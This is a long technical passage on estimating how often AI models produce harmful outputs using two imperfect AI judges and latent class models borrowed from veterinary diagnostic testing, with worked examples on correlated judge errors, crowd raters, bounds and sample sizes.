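A search in December 2026 found no published study that applies the two-judge, two-population design to AI judges' verdicts on harm. The closest study it found, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), fits a latent class model to repeated verdicts from a single AI judge on whether answers are correct. On one benchmark, the smallest judge tested accepted 78.6% of wrong answers and about 88% of right ones, a difference of only about 9 percentage points. If all wrong answers were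 equally likely to be accepted, a majority vote over many repetitions would accept nearly every one. If the judge accepts some wrong answers every time, repeating the question cannot reveal them.

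## Toxicity labels from three language models and three people

A judge that always makes the same mistake will repeat it on a second call, so a second opinion helps only if it comes from a judge that makes different mistakes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer) gives enough detail about one set of toxicity labels to measure how far this is true of language models.

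The labels come from a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues. Experts determined that 650 of 1,000 responses were toxic. Three language models and three people also labeled every response for toxicity. Toxic responses stand in for harmful outputs here.

| Annotator | Share flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 53.6% | 0.786 | 0.929 | 0.715 |
| Person 2 | 62.7% | 0.857 | 0.800 | 0.657 |
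| Person 3 | 60.1% | 0.852 | 0.866 | 0.718 |
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 0.795 | 0.871 | 0.666 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 0.662 | 0.849 | 0.511 |
| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 0.345 | 0.863 | 0.208 |

All three models date from 2023, and current judges are much better, so the error rates matter less than how the errors overlap.

### How often the models err together

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer give the share of responses that none, one, two or all three of the models flagged, separately for toxic and non-toxic responses. These shares correspond to the following counts.

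| Models that flagged the response | Toxic | Non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 256 |
| One | 115 | 57 |
| Two | 273 | 22 |
| All three | 170 | 15 |
| Total | 650 | 350 |

If the models had erred independently, all three would have missed about 30 toxic responses (650 × 0.205 × 0.338 × 0.655), but all three missed 92. All three would also have flagged about one non-toxic response, but all three flagged 15.

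We can turn this into a correlation using the variance of the number of flags per response. A verdict with flag probability p has variance p(1 − p), and the variance of a sum of independent verdicts is the sum of their variances. For toxic responses, independence would give a variance of 0.163 + 0.224 + 0.226 = 0.613, but the variance in the table is 0.965. The extra 0.353 is twice the sum of the three pairwise covariances, which is therefore 0.176. Dividing this by the sum of the three products of standard deviations, 0.607, gives an average correlation of 0.29. For non-toxic responses, independence would give a variance of 0.359, the variance in the table is 0.626, and the average correlation is 0.134 / 0.358 = 0.37.

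The pairs differ widely, which the averages don't show. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer also publish how often each combination of verdicts occurred, pooling toxic and non-toxic responses, so we can compare the number of responses both judges in a pair flagged with the number we would expect if their errors were independent.

| Pair | Joint flags | Expected if independent | Correlation within a class |
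|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | 435 | 349 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 and Claude-2 | 220 | 184 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 | 195 | 155 | 0.21 |

The two OpenAI models shared far more errors with each other than either shared with Claude-2.

The formulas for three judges from the machine-learning section give a toxicity rate of 51% for these verdicts, when the true rate is 65%, and sensitivities of 0.97, 0.87 and 0.43 instead of 0.80, 0.66 and 0.34. All three models missed the same 92 toxic responses, and the calculation treats most of these as non-toxic, which lowers the rate and makes the models look more sensitive.

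### What shared errors do to a two-judge estimate

When harm is rare, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose judges 1 and 2 keep their usual error rates on models A and B, but their verdicts have a correlation of 0.3 among harmful outputs and among harmless ones. Each judge's flag rate stays the same, and only the overlap between their flags changes.

Among harmful outputs, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.400 × 0.433 = 0.052, so both judges flag a harmful output with probability 0.652 instead of 0.600. Among harmless outputs, it is 0.3 × 0.218 × 0.196 = 0.013, so both flag a harmless output with probability 0.015 instead of 0.002. Both judges now flag about 13.0 harmful and 14.5 harmless outputs from model A, a total of 27.6 instead of 14. For model B, the total is about 142 instead of 122.

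The tuberculin formulas then give ratios of 1.393 and 6.135, and harm rates of 3.8% and 19.9%, a difference of 16.1 percentage points. The table shows the results for other correlations.

| Correlation in both classes | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, model A | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| Harm rate, model B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Sensitivity, judge 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
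| Sensitivity, judge 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| False-positive rate, judge 1 | 5.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| False-positive rate, judge 2 | 4.0% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 1.1% |

Independent judges with the error rates estimated for a correlation of 0.3 would both flag a harmless output less than once in model A's 1,000 outputs. The latent class model therefore counts nearly all of the 14.5 shared false alarms as harm. It still fits all eight counts exactly, and adding more models would not reveal the mistake, as the COVID-19 section showed.

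As with the tuberculin tests, shared false alarms raise the estimated rate and shared misses lower it. With shared false alarms only, the estimates would be 4.3% for model A and 21.9% for model B. With shared misses only, they would be 1.8% and 18.2%. The two effects nearly cancel for model B. For model A, shared false alarms have the larger effect because there are 49 harmless outputs for every harmful one.

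For this pair of judges and a correlation of 0.3, the result for any model is

estimated harm rate = 2.0% + 0.895 × true harm rate.

A model that never produced a harmful output would appear to have a harm rate of 2%. The estimate is too high when the true rate is below about 19% and too low when it is above that. A developer would conclude that model B is 5.3 times as harmful as model A, when it is actually ten times as harmful.

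### Choosing two AI judges

Newer models are more accurate than the three in the toxicity study, but their remaining errors overlap at least as much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges which of two responses was better and compared the answers with reference labels. They used 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general collection, and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set. The judges were six frontier models (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models) and five small open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

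| Average correlation between two judges' errors | RewardBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Among GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Among three Gemini models | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| All frontier pairs from different providers | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| One frontier and one open-weight judge | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Two open-weight judges | 0.20 | 0.29 |

On the safety pairs, when one of GPT, Claude and Grok was wrong, another was also wrong 72% of the time, 2.5 times its usual error rate, even though the three come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found average correlations of 0.33 to 0.39 among nine models on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. On one of the data sets,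 correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

Wrong reference labels may explain part of the overlap, because when a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong. If 10% of the labels were wrong, two judges that were each right 95% of the time and erred independently would have a measured error correlation of 0.61. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely raised the average correlation, from 0.208 to 0.226. But they tested this on small open-weight judges, which were wrong so often that a few bad labels made little difference. These figures describe choices between two responses, so they are only a rough guide to how often two judges flag the same harmless output.

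The dependence between the *AgentRewardBench* judges, mentioned in the last section, is closer to the quantity the two-judge design requires. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* reports it as 0.41 to 0.70 among runs of similar length with the same true outcome. Two of those judges were built on the same model.

A low correlation is not enough to make a good pair, because the damage also depends on the judges' gaps. Imagine applying the tuberculin formulas to one population of only non-toxic responses and another of only toxic ones. The difference between a judge's two flag rates is then its gap, and the ratio r for each population is

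r = conditional covariance / (gap 1 × gap 2).

Independent errors would give r = 0 and estimates of 0% and 100%. If each pair's correlation is the same in both classes, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo would give 10% and 82%. GPT-4 and Claude-2, whose correlation is less than half as high, would give 10% and 81%. The lower correlation distorted the estimates about as much because Claude-2's gap was so small.

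The same ratio favours mixing judges on the safety pairs. If each judge errs equally often in both directions, the ratio is about 0.70 for a pair from GPT, Claude and Grok, and about 0.35 for a frontier judge paired with an open-weight one. Even a very different kind of judge may not be independent, though. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models that grade answers against a rubric, and found that the two kinds make correlated errors.

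It is also safer to avoid judges from the companies whose models are being tested. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), judges from four providers scored models from the same four. When a judge and a model shared a provider, the judge's ratings shifted by 0.35 in log-odds, after adjusting for each judge's general severity. If each model is treated as a population, a shift like this breaks the assumption that a judge's accuracy is constant across populations. Leaving out any one judge did not change the ranking of the four models.

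### Calling one judge twice

A cheap way to get a second set of verdicts is to ask the same model again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tests this with 52,500 verdicts from seven open-weight models, which judged each answer ten times. On the half of the data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93. The number of independent verdicts that ten calls are worth is

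10 / (1 + 9 × correlation),

which is 1.8 at the low end and 1.07 at the high end.

Suppose we entered two calls to judge 1 as if they were two judges, with a correlation of 0.7, about the median in that study. The estimated harm rates would be 5.6% for model A and 20.1% for model B. Judge 1's estimated sensitivity would be 0.94 instead of 0.80, and its estimated false-positive rate 1.3% instead of 5%. As the correlation approaches 1, the estimated harm rates approach the flag rates of 6.5% and 20%, and the judge's estimated error rates approach zero. In the study's own data, a latent class model that treated verdicts as independent also underestimated the judges' total error rate, in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and data tested.

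Rewording the prompt makes the verdicts differ more, but not necessarily in a useful way. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge, Claude Sonnet, 12 versions of its instructions. The harm rate changed by up to 24.2 percentage points, about as much as when different judge models were used (25.0 points). The rate changed most for copyright and not at all for harassment. This pattern suggests that the wording altered what the judge counted as harmful, in which case the prompts did not all measure the same thing.

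In the worst case, agreement between judgements carries no information about whether they are right. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, studied repeated judgements on a set of comparisons designed to mislead judges. Later verdicts supported the first choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong.

### An AI judge and crowd raters

People share fewer errors with each other than language models do. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, and human annotators to 4.0 to 5.8 by the same measure. The comparison is biased in favour of people because Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 human annotators.

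The two-judge design needs the correlation between a person's errors and a model's. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer publish the joint verdicts of the three models, but not of models and people, so the correlation cannot be calculated from their toxicity data. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025), Zhang, Pang and colleagues assume that a careful person's answer and a model's are independent given the true label. There are three reasons to doubt this assumption for harm labels.

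The same outputs may be hard for both language models and people to label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 language models, three trained coders and 165 crowd workers on texts from 14 political science studies. Models disagreed with people mostly on texts where people also disagreed with each other, and the crowd workers struggled with the same ambiguous texts.

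Two judges' errors will be correlated if both judges find the same outputs hard, even if they have nothing else in common. In the last section's example, three-quarters of model B's harmful outputs were blatant, and judge 1 caught 90% of those and 50% of the subtle ones. If a crowd rater has the same detection rates, and the two judges' errors are independent within each kind of output, the covariance over all harmful outputs is 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.03, a correlation of 0.19.

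Harmless outputs can mislead both judges in the same way. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), AI judges marked answers to riddles from many cultures, and each agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Yet two AI judges both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Strong models write plausible wrong answers, and a hurried crowd rater may accept them too.

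Another difficulty is that the people in a crowd change. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Suppose careful raters have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the other 56% of raters flag half of all outputs at random. A randomly chosen rater would then have a sensitivity of 0.68 and a false-positive rate of 30%. The crowd would be a weak judge, but still valid for the two-judge design if raters received outputs from both models at random, because its average accuracy would then be the same on each model. If the developer started screening raters after they labeled model A's outputs but before they labeled model B's, the crowd's accuracy would differ greatly between the models, violating the assumption of constant accuracy.

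Raters may also ask an AI system for the answer. Zhang, Pang and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models for a summarising task. A survey cited in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) found that 34% of participants on Prolific, another platform, said they used language models for open-ended questions. Both figures are for writing tasks, and the share may be lower for simple labels.

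If 34% of crowd verdicts were copied from judge 1 and the rest came from people as accurate as judge 2, the correlation between the crowd's verdicts and judge 1's would be 0.32 among harmful outputs and 0.36 among harmless ones. The estimated harm rate for model A would be 4.2%, twice the true rate. The crowd's verdicts would be hardly more independent of judge 1's than a second AI judge's, and would cost much more.

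Zhang, Pang and colleagues propose a way to detect workers who copy answers from a language model. The person running the study has a language model label the same items, and scores each worker by how well their answers match other workers' answers beyond what the model's labels explain. A worker who only copies should score close to zero. Tests on two data sets of subjective labels suggested that the method works against workers who copy some answers and guess others, but not against every strategy. It works best if the labels come from the model that the workers used.

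### What the hidden class means

A badly defined target can make judges' errors dependent. Suppose 10% of a model's answers comply with a harmful request, but only 2% of all its answers are harmful, because the other compliant answers are vague or useless. Two judges each flag 90% of the answers that comply and 1% of the others, and their flags are independent given whether an answer complies.

If we define harm as complying, the judges satisfy the independence assumption perfectly. If we define it as giving real help to someone dangerous, they share false alarms on all the useless answers, and their labels have a correlation of 0.78 on harmless outputs. The counts are the same under both definitions. A latent class model selects the division that makes the errors independent, so it would estimate a harm rate of 10%, counting every output that complied as harmful.

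That definition suits some studies. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), human labellers separated harmful from non-harmful compliance, but the researchers counted both as signs of vulnerability. This is reasonable for testing whether safety training holds, but it would overstate how often the model does harm. Their judge also labelled many refusals as compliance.

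Answers that only partly comply are especially difficult to label. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters sorted 240 responses into refusals, harmful compliance, and ambiguous or partial cases. After the raters settled their disagreements, only 132 responses had a clear label. GPT-4o agreed with them on 103 of those, and Llama Guard on 102. The researchers had deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed, so ambiguous cases are less common in ordinary data. Yang and colleagues note that safety classifiers may also misjudge answers that combine a refusal with unsafe help. A latent class model with two classes has no separate class for such answers, so it assigns them according to the judges' votes.

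The hidden class can also leave out some kinds of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* reports that AI judges recognise explicit harm such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. If neither judge ever flagged bad financial advice, the model would classify all of it as harmless and leave those misses out of its estimates of the judges' sensitivity.

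### Estimating harm without assuming independence

Because language models share so much of their training, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer drop the independence assumption. Without it, the verdicts alone don't narrow down the share of toxic responses at all. If the models flag toxic and non-toxic responses in exactly the same pattern, any toxicity rate, such as 37%, is consistent with the observed verdicts.

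Requiring toxic responses to attract at least as many flags as non-toxic ones does not help, because both could still attract equal numbers. The three economists also prove that, without further restrictions, any method whose 95% confidence intervals are always valid must return the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

Outside information about accuracy is what narrows the range. Suppose we know from other data that a judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b. The judge flags at least a share a of the toxic responses, so

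harm rate ≤ flag rate / a.

It flags at most a share 1 − b of the non-toxic responses, and it cannot flag more than all of the toxic ones, so

harm rate ≥ (flag rate − (1 − b)) / b.

For GPT-4, the limits are 0.562 / 0.795 = 0.707 and (0.562 − 0.129) / 0.871 = 0.497. Neither limit depends on how the judges' errors are related.

| Verdicts used | Measured accuracy as the minimum | Cautious minimum |
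|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49.7–70.7% | 46.8–74.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.1–73.0% | 35.1–78.5% |
| Claude-2 | 15.6–78.9% | 10.5–90.6% |
| Only the number of flags per response | 34.8–73.1% | 30.8–78.8% |

The cautious column uses a lower confidence limit in place of each measured accuracy. GPT-4 alone gives the tightest limits at both ends, and adding the other two models does not narrow the range. In the first column, the range is almost twice as wide if we know only how many models flagged a response rather than which ones, so a developer should store each judge's verdict separately.

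These ranges all contain the true 65%, but they are wider than necessary because they allow GPT-4's sensitivity to be anywhere from 0.795 to 1. With both measured error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction from the first section gives (0.562 − 0.129) / 0.666 = 65.0%. This match is guaranteed because the error rates come from the same 1,000 responses. Allowing for sampling error in both rates, in both directions, would give a range of about 60% to 70%. Most of the width therefore comes from using one-sided information about accuracy, not from dropping independence.

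Wide bounds can still show which of two models has the higher harm rate. If we know only that judge 1's sensitivity is at least 0.80 and its specificity at least 0.95, and that judge 2's are at least 0.75 and 0.96, then however strongly the judges' errors are related, model A's harm rate is between 1.6% and 7.2% and model B's is between 15.8% and 24.3%, so model B's is higher.

In an appendix, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer extend their method to several groups of items. They let the share of toxic responses differ between groups but assume that the models' pattern of verdicts on toxic responses is the same in every group, as is their pattern on non-toxic ones. This keeps Hui and Walter's assumption of constant accuracy across groups but drops their assumption that the judges' errors are independent. They recommend the extension only when errors are likely to be stable across groups.

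This can fail in the study's own data, which include flag counts from three language models for another 28,194 responses. The models unanimously flagged 44% of these. Among the 1,000 responses that experts checked, they unanimously flagged 26% of the toxic ones and 4% of the non-toxic ones. Any mix of toxic and non-toxic responses flagged at those rates would give a figure between 4% and 26%, so the pattern of verdicts must differ between the two sets. The extra responses may be more blatantly toxic, or their labels may have been collected differently.

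### The case for reporting a point estimate

This example also supports the best argument for the two-judge estimate, which is that Hui and Walter's method estimates error rates on the same outputs whose harm rate we want. The bounds need accuracy figures from other data, and those figures can be wrong for these outputs. Both approaches rely on assumptions, and it is not obvious which assumption is worse.

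As in Gustafson's simulations, an estimate that assumes independence can be useful even when the assumption is false. With a correlation of 0.3 and a true harm rate of 2% for model A, the estimate is 3.8%, which removes more than half of the error in judge 1's flag rate of 6.5%. The method did worse on the toxicity data, where the three-judge estimate of 51% was further from the true 65% than GPT-4's flag rate of 56%.

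A better defence is to report how the estimate changes with the assumed correlation. Suppose a developer observes the counts that judges with a correlation of 0.3 would produce, but doesn't know the correlation.

| Assumed correlation in both classes | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, model A | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Harm rate, model B | 19.9% | 19.9% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

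With these counts, a correlation above about 0.43 would require a negative harm rate for model A, which is impossible. The estimate for model B is reliable throughout this range, but the estimate for model A could be six times too high. The table assumes the same correlation in both classes, and different correlations would change model B's estimate too.

The correlation can also be estimated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* does this for repeated calls to one judge by assuming that each answer's probability of acceptance is drawn from a beta distribution. The model needs at least five verdicts per answer. On balanced data, its 95% intervals contained the true share of correct answers in 90% of cases, much more often than when independence was assumed. However, the correlation is identified only because of the beta assumption, and balanced data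 are far from a harm rate of 2%. The method worked well only when the judge's gap was large.

Ameur and colleagues accept a range based on an assumed limit to the dependence only if that limit comes from outside evidence, such as human labels. Without such evidence, they recommend reporting the estimate under independence with a sensitivity curve, and not ranking the agents. In their simulations with three judges, the typical error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the dependence grew. With expert labels on a random 10% of runs, the error stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 points. When there is a budget for human labels, they recommend using the random audit as the main estimate and the panel of judges as a sensitivity analysis.

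## A harm-rate study with two judges and two models, worked from sampling to report

Ameur and colleagues advise using the random audit as the main estimate, but a developer can do this only if they can afford expert labels. To compare what the judges and experts each contribute, we can run the invented example as a study, first without expert labels and then with 100.

### Drawing the outputs

The developer draws 1,000 prompts at random from the traffic it cares about and collects one answer per prompt from each model. One answer to each of 1,000 prompts is better than ten answers to each of 100, because answers to the same prompt tend to be harmful or harmless together. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good coding agents on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between agents in 18.8% of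 simulations, compared with 3.5% when each repository was the unit of analysis.

The developer must also decide whether the harm rate describes these 1,000 answers or everything the model would write. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy and Prevalence Inferences Based on Joint and Sequential Testing* (Johnson, Su and Gardner, 2004) adapted the two-test model to studies that test a whole village or herd. The adapted model tended to give less uncertainty about prevalence than the usual model, but not about the tests' accuracy. The calculations below treat the answers as a sample from a much larger set.

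### From eight counts to two harm rates

The counts from the first section were 14, 51, 40 and 895 for model A and 122, 78, 60 and 740 for model B. The tuberculin formulas use only the flag rates and the joint flag rate.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 flags | 0.065 | 0.200 | D1 = 0.135 |
| Judge 2 flags | 0.054 | 0.182 | D2 = 0.128 |
| Both flag | 0.014 | 0.122 | |
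| Covariance c | 0.014 − 0.065 × 0.054 = 0.01049 | 0.122 − 0.200 × 0.182 = 0.08560 | |
| Ratio r = c / (D1 × D2) | 0.6071 | 4.9537 | 4.3466 |

The two ratios sum to 5.5608, so

1/d² = 1 + 2(5.5608) + 4.3466² = 31.01,

and the difference d between the harm rates is 0.1796. The sum of the harm rates is 1 − 4.3466 × 0.1796 = 0.2195. Half of the sum minus the difference is 0.020, and half of the sum plus the difference is 0.200, so the estimates are 2.0% for model A and 20.0% for model B. Dividing D1 and D2 by d gives gaps of 0.75 and 0.71, and the flag rates then give false-positive rates of 5.0% and 4.0%.

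### How much depends on 14 outputs

Suppose each judge flags the same number of outputs as before, but the number of model A's outputs flagged by both judges changes. A count of 14 has a standard error of nearly 4, so 7 and 21 are each about two standard errors away.

| Estimate | 7 joint flags | 14 joint flags | 21 joint flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, model A | 0.6% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Harm rate, model B | 17.8% | 20.0% | 22.4% |
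| Sensitivity, judge 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| False-positive rate, judge 1 | 6.0% | 5.0% | 3.8% |

If the two judges' flags were unrelated, 65 × 54 / 1,000 = 3.5 outputs would get both by chance. Only the other 10 or so joint flags are evidence of harm. Each one adds about 0.2 percentage points to model A's estimate, a tenth of its value, so one careless verdict can matter. It also changes model B's estimate, even though model B's counts stay the same, because the analysis uses the same judge error rates for both models.

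The standard error is 0.7 points for model A and 2.3 points for model B when the sampling noise in all eight counts is carried through the formulas. The 95% intervals are roughly 0.6–3.4% and 15.6–24.4%. With an infallible judge, the standard errors would be 0.4 and 1.3 points. For model A, 1,000 outputs rated by two imperfect judges give about the same precision as 370 rated by an infallible one, if the assumptions hold.

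The estimates would be less precise if the models' harm rates were closer together. In the table below, model A's harm rate stays at 2%, the judges are the same, and each model supplies 1,000 outputs.

| True harm rate, model B | Standard error, model A | Standard error, model B | Standard error, judge 1's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 points | 2.3 points | 6 points |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 2.5 points | 13 points |
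| 5% | 1.6 points | 3.2 points | 33 points |

As in the tuberculin section, the cause is that the formulas divide by the difference between each judge's flag rates on the two models. With model B at 20%, judge 1 flags 135 more outputs from B than from A, with a standard error of 15. With model B at 5%, it flags about 22 more, with a standard error of 12.

### How many outputs to collect

About 92% of the sampling variance in model A's estimate comes from its own outputs, so a developer who mainly wants model A's harm rate and can collect 5,000 outputs would do better to take more of them from A. Taking about 4,000 from A and 1,000 from B gives a standard error of 0.40 points, compared with 0.46 for an even split. Estimating model A's rate to within half a point either way would take about 8,000 outputs from each model. With an infallible judge, it would take about 3,000 from model A alone.

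Veterinary researchers plan such studies with a method that Georgiadis, Johnson and Gardner published in 2005. *Chapter 15 Sample size*, part of an online course on latent class models, applies it to two tests, each with 90% sensitivity and specificity. The goal is to estimate the first test's accuracy to within 10 percentage points. The study needs 218 animals if prevalence is 10% in the first population and 70% in the second, and 14,356 if it is 10% and 20%. Both totals put three-quarters of the animals in the second population. An even split would reduce the larger total to about 11,400, so trying several splits is worthwhile.

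Tests with low sensitivity require even larger samples. epiR's *Sample size to validate a diagnostic test*, the manual page for a software version of the method, gives the example of a study of paratuberculosis, a gut infection of cattle, using tests with sensitivities of 35% and 53%. With prevalences of 9.3% and 20.4%, the study would need 63,887 cattle to estimate everything to within 5 percentage points.

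Adding a third test in the same population may greatly reduce the number of subjects needed, depending on the test. Dendukuri and colleagues calculated how many people a study needs for a 95% interval that averages 10 points wide, when prior information puts the prevalence between 2% and 24%.

| First two tests | Third test | Two tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–80% accurate | 85–95% accurate | 3,368 | 222 |
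| 60–80% accurate | 85–95% sensitive, 60–80% specific | 3,368 | 502 |
| 85–95% accurate | 60–80% accurate | 132 | 133 |

A range marked "accurate" applies to both sensitivity and specificity, and all the ranges represent the researchers' prior knowledge. Adding a weak test to two good ones did not reduce the total needed. When the errors of the second and third tests had a correlation of 0.25, the total in the first row rose from 222 to 280. An interval 10 points wide would give a developer little information about a harm rate near 2%, so these totals are useful for comparing designs rather than for planning a study of a safe model.

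### When the answer is impossible

If both judges had flagged only 3 of model A's outputs, fewer than the 3.5 expected by chance, the formulas would give a harm rate of −0.1%. The developer should first check the counts and the direction of the verdicts, since the estimates will be meaningless if a judge marks "safe" as 1. The developer should then work out how many outputs would have to change cells to bring the harm rate back into range. Here one would be enough, so noise explains the result, and the developer can refit the latent class model with every value restricted to between 0 and 1.

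The refitted harm rate may be exactly zero, which the developer should not publish as a finding. A Bayesian fit gives an upper limit, which is more informative. If dozens of outputs would have to change cells, it is more likely that the judges' errors are correlated or that their accuracy differs between models. Restricting the values would then hide the problem, as it may have done in the Bern study, so the developer should report the failure and move on to an audit.

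### Choosing populations and judges

These choices should be made before anyone sees a verdict, because a developer who tries several pairs of models and judges can pick the pair that gives the result they prefer.

The choice of populations comes first because it affects precision the most. *Chapter 16 Exercise 6*, from the same course, describes a planned study of a new test for *Staphylococcus aureus* in cows' udders, with bacterial culture as the second test. The expected prevalence is 5% in randomly chosen cows and 20% in cows with persistently high cell counts in their milk. Estimating the new test's accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes 1,330 cows, but the team can afford about 400.

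| Second population | Second test | Precision for sensitivity | Precision for specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% infected | Culture (sensitivity 90%, specificity 100%) | ±9 points | ±8 points |
| 20% infected | PCR (sensitivity 99%, specificity 99%) | ±14 points | ±8 points |
| 50% infected | Culture | ±5 points | ±7 points |

Sampling cows that had previously tested positive, half of which should still be infected, made 400 animals nearly enough. The exercise assumes that the new test is as sensitive in these cows as in others. The last two sections gave reasons to doubt that assumption for AI outputs when one population has much more harm than the other.

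In the middle row, the second test's errors matter more when they are false positives. PCR is the better test by most measures, but at low prevalence its 1% false-positive rate reduces precision more than culture's 10% miss rate does.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends ranking AI judges by balanced accuracy or the gap when the goal is to compare how often models misbehave. The gap does not depend on how common harm is in the test set, which is an advantage, but it also means the gap cannot identify the best judge for a particular harm rate. Suppose another judge catches only 60% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Its gap is 0.595, well below judge 1's 0.75. If we knew both judges' error rates exactly and corrected their flag rates on model A, the standard error of the estimated harm rate would be 0.7 points for the new judge and 1.0 for judge 1.

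A judge that rarely raises false alarms also limits the error from shared ones, because two judges cannot both flag more harmless outputs than either flags alone. Judge 2 flags about 39 of model A's 980 harmless outputs, and judge 1 might flag all of them too. The new judge flags only about 5. For rare harms, then, the developer should prefer two judges from different companies, at least one of which rarely raises false alarms.

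### A third population, an orientation rule and priors

A third model lets the developer use the straight-line test from the COVID-19 section to check whether each judge is equally accurate on all three models. The third model should supply as many outputs as each of the other two, since even with 1,000 outputs per model the test would usually miss a 20-point drop in one judge's sensitivity. If the check fails, the report should give the estimates from every pair of models, because the verdicts don't show which pair is right.

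The orientation rule removes the mirror solution, in which the harmful and harmless classes are swapped. *No Gold Standard Estimation of the Sensitivity and Specificity* used a version of this rule when it applied the two-test model to trypanosome parasites in western Kenya, with four host species as the populations. It restricted each test's specificity to between 50% and 100% and gave the sensitivities and prevalences flat priors.

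For AI judges, this rule can go wrong in two ways. First, it excludes a judge that flags most harmless outputs but flags harmful ones even more often. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found such judges, and requires only that a judge's two error rates add up to less than 1. Second, the rule fails to remove the mirror solution if both judges miss more than half of the harmful outputs, because each judge's specificity in the mirror solution equals the share of harmful outputs it missed, which is then above 50% and so permitted. Requiring a positive gap for one trusted judge avoids both problems.

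Priors on the error rates should come from labelled outputs like the ones under study. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* simulated this approach for cattle with prevalences of 5% and 20%, using a pilot study on animals of known status to supply the priors for a larger study on animals of unknown status. The true specificity was 99.9%, and the table shows where the lower end of the 95% interval for specificity fell in nine out of ten simulations.

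| Animals in the main study | Without pilot | With pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.9–99.5% | 99.2–99.7% |
| 10,000 | 99.5–99.8% | 99.6–99.8% |

The pilot mattered most when the main study was small, which is also when a misleading pilot would distort the results most. The developer should therefore fit the model with flat priors as well and publish both results.

### A sensitivity curve for the observed counts

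The developer cannot estimate how strongly the judges' errors are correlated from the verdicts alone, so they should repeat the calculation for a range of correlations. The results below use the counts from models A and B and assume that the correlation is the same for harmful and harmless outputs.

| Assumed correlation | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, model A | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
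| Harm rate, model B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 19.9% | 19.9% |

If the judges are equally accurate on both models, these counts rule out a correlation among false alarms above about 0.19, because model A's harm rate would have to be negative. The counts do not limit the correlation among misses in the same way. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, note that researchers often cannot tell whether dependence exists in all classes or only some, so it makes sense to vary the two correlations separately. With a correlation of 0.3 among misses and none among false alarms, the estimates are 2.3% for model A and 23.3% for model B.

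Model B's estimated harm rate is far higher than model A's in every version, but the ratio ranges from 10 to about 36. The developer can report with some confidence that model B has the higher rate, but should not report the ratio because it varies so much.

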